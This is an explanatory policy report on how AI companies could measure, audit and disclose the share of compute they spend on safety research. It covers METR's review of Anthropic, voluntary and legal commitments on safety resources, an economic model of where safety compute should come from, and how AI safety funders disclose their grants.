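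They prefer to over-count capability work because they want to verify that a company has slowed down, and for that purpose overlooking capability work is the dangerous mistake. Over-counting also suits a reader who wants a cautious estimate of safety research, but it could hinder that research if governments used the definition to limit capability compute. A team that uses human feedback to make a model more honest would then have to compete with pre-training for a limited supply of chips, and might well lose.

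Non-capabilities R&D also differs from safety research. It could include a study of how AI affects employment, and it leaves out safety projects with large capability benefits. Larsen and Dean's category is useful for pacing AI development, but it gives only a rough idea of how much a company spends on safety.

Some proposals avoid the problem by not separating safety research from other research. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause during which companies would have to spend all their compute on inference. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a hard cap on total R&D compute. Under such a cap, an inspector would only need to distinguish research from serving customers, which is much easier than judging what the research is for. But the cap would also apply to safety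 research, and the company's managers would decide how much of the reduced total went to it.

### From chip logs to a public figure

Larsen and Dean propose that a company log its workloads, classify and total them, publish the result, and have an outside auditor verify it.

The log would record all the company's compute use in chip-hours. Each entry would list the user, the type of chip, the time, and other details that depend on the kind of work.

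| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| R&D | Code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
| Serving customers | Model, amount of text, whether the text feeds into training, and a transcript unless the company has agreed to keep no data |
| Internal inference | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model, amount of text, the work being monitored, and a transcript if the company may keep one |

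The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many experiments themselves. If a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method, the agent might launch 40 test runs. Without the links, an auditor would see a conversation and 40 jobs, and would have trouble working out what the jobs were for.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into one unit, and the conversion rate can noticeably change the safety share. For example, safety teams might use 100,000 hours on H100s while other teams use 400,000 hours on a newer chip. The safety share is then 11.1 percent if one hour on the newer chip counts as 2 H100-hours, and 9.1 percent if it counts as 2.5. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

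AI systems and people would classify the work together, and the company would also estimate how much compute was idle.

The company would then publish its allocation, for example every two weeks, with a summary of its method, the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute.

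This sample could be surprisingly powerful. Suppose a fraction *f* of the compute in the category really belongs under capability, and readers would recognise such a project from its description. The chance that at least one of the 30 projects is misplaced is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)³⁰

If a tenth of the compute is misplaced, the chance of catching some of it in one disclosure is 96 percent. If only 2 percent is misplaced, the chance is 45 percent in one disclosure and 97 percent after six disclosures over twelve weeks, provided each uses a fresh sample. The weak point is the assumption that readers can recognize misplaced compute from a project's description. A one-paragraph description of an interpretability project may not reveal whether engineers also use the results to improve training.

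Larsen and Dean want the company to publish its figures in a channel where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully themselves to avoid lying. They acknowledge that executives could still deceive the public, and that employees could mislead their own executives.

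### One company, several safety shares

The invented company in Larsen and Dean's example has not slowed down, and it divides its compute as follows.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers, where the text feeds into training | 2% |

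If this company treats non-capabilities R&D as its safety research, it can say that safety gets 4 percent of its compute, or 6 percent of its R&D compute (4 of 68 units). If it adds the 4 units of classifiers to both safety and the R&D total, it can report 11 percent (8 of 72).

A company that publishes the whole table can't mislead readers much by choosing a favourable total, since anyone can recalculate the safety share using a different one. But readers can't adjust for a doubtful classification unless the company lists mixed work separately.

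### How large is the error?

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to misreport. Errors can come from converting between chips, classifying projects, and compute missing from the logs. They claim that further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under such pressure. This is their own estimate for a system that no company appears to have tried, so it is best treated as a target.

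An error of 6 percentage points would hardly matter for their main purpose. In their example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities R&D falls from 66 percent of compute (including the customer use that feeds into training) to 20 percent, and an auditor would still notice that drop despite the error.

The same error could make a safety share almost meaningless. If auditors mistakenly accepted 6 percent of the company's capabilities R&D as other research, they would misclassify 3.8 of the 64 units, and non-capabilities R&D would appear to nearly double, from 4 to 7.8 percent. Because capability work is so much larger than safety work, mislabelling a small fraction of it can greatly inflate the safety share. An auditor verifying a safety share should therefore spend most of their time on the projects the company labelled as safety. There are far fewer of them, and the auditor could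 examine the largest individually.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

An audit of this kind requires a company to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets. The review of Anthropic by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most extensive public test of such disclosure so far. METR set out to learn whether AI was speeding up the company's research, which required much of the same information as an audit of safety compute would.

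The review lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it received, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models
- measures of training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously
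- about 15 interviews with important staff.

Two of Anthropic's researchers also spent a lot of time collecting data for METR and explaining it.

The interviews could not cover some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information altogether in a few cases. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's summary also doesn't mention a complete log of workloads, which an auditor would need to verify the share of compute spent on safety. Anthropic's 6 percent figure therefore remains self-reported.

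METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders who relied on public models would have got a lower number.

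But access did not remove the need for judgement. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other labs. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and individual speed differs from the speed of a whole company. An auditor of safety compute would face similar choices about mixed projects, even with access to every log.

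### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and their agreement let the company redact any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

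ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the arguments for and against them.

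METR could not overrule the redactions, but it had kept the right to tell readers that they existed and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed. According to Infobae, METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

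Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR's own description is more cautious: much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Seeing the redacted evidence might therefore not settle the question.

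### What outside reviewers have caught

METR's reviews have still corrected the public record in ways that required inside access. On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had read both the public and private versions of the company's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

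In an earlier review of the same part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found a simpler mistake. The company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR also judged the survey too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. It agreed with the report's conclusion only because of other evidence, and said Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate to establish it. A compute figure could easily contain similar errors, for instance if a company counted every unlabeled job as safety research.

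Reviewer access also has limits. The February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected the argument to depend on, but it could not publish the answers.

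One partial remedy is for the reviewer to judge the redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its Opus 4.6 model. METR assessed what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and how much the missing parts mattered. An auditor of compute could do the same, and readers would then have to trust the auditor's judgment of the redactions rather than the company's.

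### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, while the review was under way, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives METR broader access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

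The redaction terms are much tighter than they were for the 11-week review. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask METR to remove information only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe what kind of information it removed and state publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. The share of compute that goes to safety does not seem to fall into any of these categories, so METR could probably publish it, though much depends on how Anthropic interprets them. METR may not try to measure that share, however, since its announced task is to assess risks and safety practices.

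METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to bring in embedded evaluators too.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little flattering, because bank inspectors have legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to Boston 25 News, but AI companies give it model access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's criticism of two Anthropic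 risk reports suggests that this support does not make it lenient. Still, an evaluator that depends on a company for access could lose that access if the relationship breaks down.

### How much secrecy does a compute figure need?

Arms control negotiators have faced a similar conflict between secrecy and verification. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also act as spies. The two countries eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The article argues that states trying to monitor each other's AI development face this conflict too, because each additional check may expose valuable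 information, while protecting that information leaves more doubt.

An AI company can hire an auditor who promises to keep its secrets, an option the two governments lacked because inspectors from a rival country would report what they saw to their own side. The auditor can read the full logs, while the public gets only the totals and an opinion on whether they are accurate. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report too, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then check METR's reasoning without Anthropic revealing it to competitors.

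A safety share also needs much less secrecy than the evidence in METR's report, because a percentage wouldn't help a rival build anything. Frequent disclosures might reveal when a company had started a large training run, but the company could reduce this risk by publishing quarterly or after a delay.

The project descriptions are more sensitive than the totals. Larsen and Dean reduce the risk by sampling only from non-capabilities projects, which by definition should contain little that would help a competitor build a stronger model. If a company objected that even a short description of such a project would reveal a valuable technique, an auditor would have good reason to ask whether the project should have been classified as capabilities work.

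## Must companies disclose or reserve compute for safety, and should they?

No law or international agreement appears to require AI companies to disclose how much compute they use for safety or to reserve a minimum share for it. Several documents commit companies to giving safety enough resources, but each company decides how much is enough. Some researchers want a fixed minimum instead, and an economist has modelled how much extra safety compute might reduce the danger and who should give up the compute.

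### "Sufficient" and "appropriate" resources

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, set limits on acceptable risk, and stay within those limits. They also promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to meeting these commitments, according to the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

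The resources promised in the Seoul commitments are for managing the risks of a company's own models. A company could keep that promise without funding any research on how to control much more capable future systems. Fortune reported the Superalignment team's compute shortage on the same day as the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI could sign them without giving that team any more compute.

The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, including the one on resources. They may withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society, but should still share it with trusted parties such as their home governments. They would find it hard to withhold a yearly safety share on those grounds, since rivals would learn very little from it. The signatories have therefore arguably already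 promised to publish something about safety resources, though nobody can force them to.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models that could cause harm on a large scale. Companies that sign it agree that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", including staff, money, information and "computational resources". The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

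This standard also gives companies a lot of discretion. The resources go to people responsible for managing risk, such as a chief risk officer, so a team doing long-term research may not be entitled to them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, although they must set their criteria in advance. A company with looser criteria could justify giving its safety staff fewer chips.

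Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must record the key decisions in their risk management and show the record to the EU's AI Office on request. A board's decision about compute for safety tests could well be one of these, so European officials can probably find out more than the public. Companies publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may first remove sensitive commercial information. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that following the code is optional because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, began on 2 August 2026.

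California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq. Neither law appears to require developers to publish a figure for compute.

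Anthropic wants a federal law that would add regular risk reports, independent reviews, and fines tied to a company's global revenue. Its summary of the proposal doesn't include a minimum safety share or a requirement that companies publish their share. The law would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D, among others, so regulators would need to define AI R&D. They could use the same definition to calculate what share of a company's AI R&D goes to safety.

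Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check safety compute only if a company's internal controls covered it.

| Document | Resources for safety | Figure for safety compute | Outside check |
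|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "Sufficient" | None required | Details shared with governments "as appropriate" |
| EU code, 2025 | "Appropriate", including compute | None required | AI Office can request records |
| California's SB 53 | No requirement found | No requirement found | Independent review not required, by Anthropic's account |
| New York's RAISE Act | No requirement found | No requirement found | Independent review not required, by Anthropic's account |
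| White House Accord, 2026 | No requirement found | No requirement found | External auditor |

### What investors learn

A company that sells shares to the public must publish audited accounts and can face penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore more reliable than a blog post, but it was written to help investors value the company.

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent of the 2026 spending therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Tom's Hardware gives a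 figure of 66 percent. The difference, about $640 million, is probably the cost of serving free users.

That 73 percent includes safety research, but the filing does not appear to separate it from capability research. Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main lessons, none of which concerns the amount spent on safety. He thinks Anthropic is downplaying the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would make sense in a document for investors, who may see safety compute mainly as an expense.

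The prospectus still gives outsiders a total in dollars, which OpenAI's 2023 promise did not. If Anthropic also published a dollar amount for safety compute, readers could calculate its share of the total. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, and its filing could make a similar calculation possible.

### Proposals for a minimum share

The best-known proposed minimum comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who argued in *Science* in 2024 that at least one third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. That share is not directly comparable with Anthropic's figures, because budgets include salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" covers more than the safety research those figures include.

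If the rule applied only to compute, a third of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be roughly $2 billion. That is between five and six times the $356 million it would be at the 6 percent figure Anthropic gave for July. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU code a year later, so the code's lack of any number is unlikely to be an oversight.

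In 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of compute for transparent safety research and for serving customers. Together, the two minimums would limit capability research. If a law reserved 40 percent of compute for customers and 15 percent for safety (invented figures), at most 45 percent would be left for building stronger models. With only a safety minimum, a company could take the chips it needed for safety research from its customers and continue developing new models at full speed. The project would also restrict which models companies can use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk.

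### Gan's model of who should pay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two places where extra safety compute could come from. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. Throughout this period, a lab divides its compute among three uses:

capability share + safety share + customer share = 100%

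Gan starts with 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and calls this "full speed". Safety gets 9 percent of the compute that goes to research (5 of 55 percentage points), which is more than the 6 percent Anthropic reported.

Capability research makes AI more powerful, but with diminishing returns. Halving its share slows progress to 71 percent of its previous speed and lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 22. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. In Gan's baseline, half of this learning needs no compute of its own, such as what staff learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

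speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the safety share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of the risk builds up with each month that a model of a given ability is in use, and some comes with each increase in ability, however slowly it happens. Gan adds up both kinds, after subtracting what safety knowledge prevents, to get a total hazard H:

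probability of catastrophe = 1 − e⁻ᴴ

If the extra safety compute comes from customers, stronger models arrive on the same dates and customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time to prepare for each new level of ability, but the world also spends longer exposed to the risks of the current one. On balance, safety compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than the same amount taken from customers.

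But slower research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available once the lab no longer needs them for capability research. If customers could use all those chips, they would lose 68 percent more in services if the lab took compute from capability research than if it took compute from them directly. Gaining 25 percent more safety isn't worth that loss, so the compute should come from customers. If customers could use none of the freed chips, taking compute from capability research would reduce their losses by about 6 percent and remove more hazard, so some of the compute should come from research too.

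Taking extra safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period. Below that threshold, the reverse is true.

### From 75 to 51 percent

Gan then asks how much the risk would fall if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, about two months' worth. Capability research keeps 50 percent of the compute in every row of the table.

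| Plan | Safety share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

The last two plans do better because safety knowledge gained early reduces more of the later danger. The lab also has fewer chips and weaker models early on, so customers lose less when it moves a given share of compute to safety.

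Gan ran the same twelve-stage calculation with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, and the risk fell to 14 percent. In both cases the plan removes a little less than half of the total hazard. The results look so different only because the starting risks differ.

Letting the lab also take compute from capability research lowers the 51 percent risk by less than one percentage point. The reduction is much larger when customers give up more of their services. If they gave up 69 percent, the risk would be 30 percent with all the compute coming from customers. If capability research also contributed, the risk would fall to 21 percent when customers could later use all the freed chips, or to 14.5 percent when they could use none.

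None of these numbers is a forecast. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same inputs and describes them as judgments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites surveys with far lower estimates, in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Gan's plan would reduce a 10 percent risk to about 5 percent, and a 5 percent risk to about 2.6 percent.

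An even more important assumption is that safety research works. The AI Futures Project judged that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause during which safety research continued, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore assumes that more compute would make AI safer, and can't be used as evidence for it. It is more useful for comparing ways to pay for safety and for deciding when to spend the compute.

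Whether safety compute should come from customers or capability research also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. If capability research uses more than 64 percent, the loss from slowing it down is so small that research is always the better source. Gan concludes that Anthropic's accounts for 2026 support taking compute from research, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. But that 73 percent includes free users and safety work. If Tom's Hardware's 66 percent is the true figure for research and internal use, subtracting about 4 percentage points for safety leaves 62 percent, slightly below the 64 percent threshold. The accounts are not detailed enough to settle whether Anthropic's customers or its capability research should give up the compute.

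### The case for a fixed share

If the law set a minimum amount of compute for safety, a safety team wouldn't have to keep arguing for its share, as OpenAI's Superalignment team had to. A legal minimum with a stated total and an auditor would also be much harder to reduce unnoticed.

A regulator may also lose less than expected by setting the share before it knows how well safety research works. Gan tested 13 assumptions about how safety research works, and compared the constant share a regulator would choose without knowing which was correct with the best constant share under each. In the ten cases where safety work did not also advance capability, not knowing added at most 0.28 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

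A law can also bind competitors at the same time, whereas a company that gives more compute to safety on its own may fall behind rivals that don't. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three racing labs that face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which falls to 5.8 percent under a common rule. A starting risk of 25 percent falls to 3.8 percent. These figures use the same kind of assumed inputs as Gan's. The paper's model is mainly about how fast labs develop capability, so it supports binding all companies together more than it supports any particular safety share.

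### Relabelling, waste and a shortage of people

Suppose a law requires 15 percent of R&D compute to go to safety, and a company with 100 units uses 6 for safety. It could move 9 units out of capability research, which would slow down its next model. Or it could relabel 9 of its 94 capability units as safety, which would barely affect its research. Many projects serve both purposes, so the company might be able to do this without lying.

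Auditors could catch the crudest relabelling, but the law would also have to define safety research. In the earlier example, three people classified the same company's compute and got safety shares of 12, 6 and 3 percent because their definitions differed. A 10 percent minimum would require no change under the first definition, but under the third the company would have to more than triple its safety compute. Gan's model avoids this problem by assuming that the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and enforce the rules, and that the lab has no aims of its own.

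Gan's results suggest that sorting projects correctly is valuable. If safety work might also advance capability, and customers could later use all the freed chips, a share of compute fixed in advance could leave the risk 5.9 points higher than an informed choice would. Knowing whether the work advances capability would remove this extra risk entirely, whereas finding out if safety research was unproductive would not reduce it. A regulator might therefore gain more by paying people to examine mixed projects than by trying to measure how much each chip-hour of safety research achieves.

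One objection to a required minimum is that it would waste compute, because a safety team may not have enough good experiments to run. If Anthropic had to spend a third of its R&D compute on safety and hired nobody new, each safety researcher would have to use five to six times as much compute as now. Some would presumably run larger experiments than they needed. A law could reduce the waste by letting companies save unused compute for later or lend it to outside researchers. It could also set the minimum as a share of the whole R&D budget, as Bengio and colleagues proposed, so that a company could hire people instead of using more compute.

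AI agents are also making the shortage of people less of a constraint, because researchers can use compute to run agents that do experiments for them. Anthropic's figures suggest that safety already makes up a larger share of AI-driven research than of other research. But people still have to choose the questions and check the results, so even with agents, safety teams probably couldn't use a sudden fivefold increase in compute.

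If people really are the main constraint, slowing capability research may be the sensible response. If nine-tenths of safety learning needed no compute of its own, instead of half, doubling safety's share of compute would speed up learning by only 4 percent. Slowing capability research would still give the people doing that nine-tenths more time, and in Gan's model it would become the cheaper source of safety compute however many chips customers could use. A shortage of safety researchers is therefore a good argument against a large compute quota, but not for carrying on as before.

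### A constant share or a schedule?

If Gan is right, a constant minimum is also badly timed. The best plan in the table starts with more than a third of compute for safety and falls to 5 percent by the time AI is halfway to its final level of ability. A permanent minimum of 14.8 percent would prevent that reduction and leave the risk almost 7 points higher for the same loss of services. But outsiders could distinguish a planned reduction from a company quietly abandoning its promise only if the company or the law had set out the schedule in advance.

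OpenAI's Superalignment plan implied the opposite timing, since it would probably have needed most of its compute after the team had built an automated safety researcher. That could be the better plan if the automated researcher makes each unit of safety compute far more productive. In Gan's baseline, raising safety's share of compute relative to customers' could make sense only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the takeoff period. An automated researcher might well achieve that, but a company that waits for one risks dangerous models arriving first.

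A duty to disclose would not require regulators to choose the right share or schedule now. Companies could publish their safety compute every quarter, as an amount and as a share of R&D compute, with the rule they used to classify mixed projects. They might still relabel other work as safety to look good, but they would no longer need to do so to avoid a fine. Before requiring companies to provide more chips, regulators would also learn whether safety teams use the ones they get. Disclosure would cost companies little, and the Seoul signatories have already promised some transparency about resources, so the case for disclosure is much stronger than the case for a large fixed share.

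But disclosure alone is slow. If a takeoff lasts 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example, two years of quarterly figures would arrive too late to help. Regulators could combine disclosure with a low minimum for safety compute from the start, perhaps near the 6 percent of R&D compute that Anthropic reported. A company like Anthropic would have to change almost nothing, but neither it nor its rivals could cut safety research to almost zero in a close race.

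## How do AI safety funders choose grants, and what do they publish?

Safety researchers outside AI companies rely heavily on foundations and wealthy donors. A few people at each funder judge applications, much as managers inside a company judge requests for chips. But several funders publish their recipients and the grant amounts, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also explains the algorithm that turns its evaluators' opinions into grants.

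### Who pays for safety research

The most complete recent overview is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a grant-making platform and is one of the funders the bulletin describes. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | Full-time staff for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
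| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | 2 |
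| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the total expected for 2026. Its $409 million for 2025 includes an $85 million fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building. Using that figure lowers Coefficient Giving's 2025 share to 69 percent.

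The 2026 figures are less reliable. Longview's figure comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has not published a list of its AI grants. Some money also appears twice because funders give to each other. Still, Coefficient's growth is clearly real, since it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

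There are fewer independent donors than funders. Coefficient's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Moskovitz also provided $29.0 million of SFF's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, who has funded SFF since it began, provided the other $34.1 million. Both men also funded the first round of Lightcone Commons. So a researcher whom Coefficient rejects can find new evaluators at SFF but may still be asking for Moskovitz's money. Coefficient is trying to depend less on Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors across all its causes that year, more than twice as much as before.

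Funders also support many of the same organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research nonprofit's principal supporters. Shared support can protect a grantee if one funder changes its mind, though it does less for a newcomer none of them knows. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) remarks that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

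Government funding is harder to total. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include foundations and AI companies, but Manifund found no published breakdown of their contributions, so outsiders can't tell how much is public money. In the United States, the government agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per award for a year's research on subjects such as interpretability. Coefficient expects to commit an average of more than $80 million a month in 2026, which is more than the whole Alignment Project fund.

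### What six funders disclose

The table compares six funders. If an item is marked "Not found", the funder may still have published it somewhere less prominent.

| | Coefficient Giving | SFF | Long-Term Future Fund | Manifund | Schmidt Sciences | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Topics, with favourites marked | Values and donor's priorities | Subjects and usual grant size | Each regrantor decides | Topics of each call | Not found |
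| Recipients | Database with gaps | Yes | Database | Yes | Directory up to 2025 | Not found |
| Amounts | Database with gaps | Yes, by group of evaluators | Database | Yes | Totals and ranges | Total only |
| Reasons | Brief, for some large grants | Not found for each grant | Narrative reports up to March 2024 | Public, by its own account | Not found | Not found |
| Evaluators' names | Some | 10 of 12 in 2026 | Successor's head and advisers | Regrantors | Advisory board | Not found |
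| Conflicts of interest | Rule on company shares | No public list found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Rejected applications | Not found | No list, but some near misses | Not found | Proposals are public | Not found | Not found |

Recipients and amounts are the easiest details to find, but even these records can be badly incomplete. Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million of grants for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund checked, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. It omitted $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Coefficient had announced all three grants elsewhere, but anyone who used only the database to calculate which subjects it favours would have left out more than $240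 million.

Records also change after publication. Coefficient's total for catastrophic-risk grants in 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, probably because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. Anyone who studies these databases should save a dated copy.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to write narrative reports on its payouts, but the last one covers grants up to March 2024. The fund closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised quarterly reports. Schmidt Sciences had planned to decide on two of its 2026 funding calls in the summer but had announced no awards by November.

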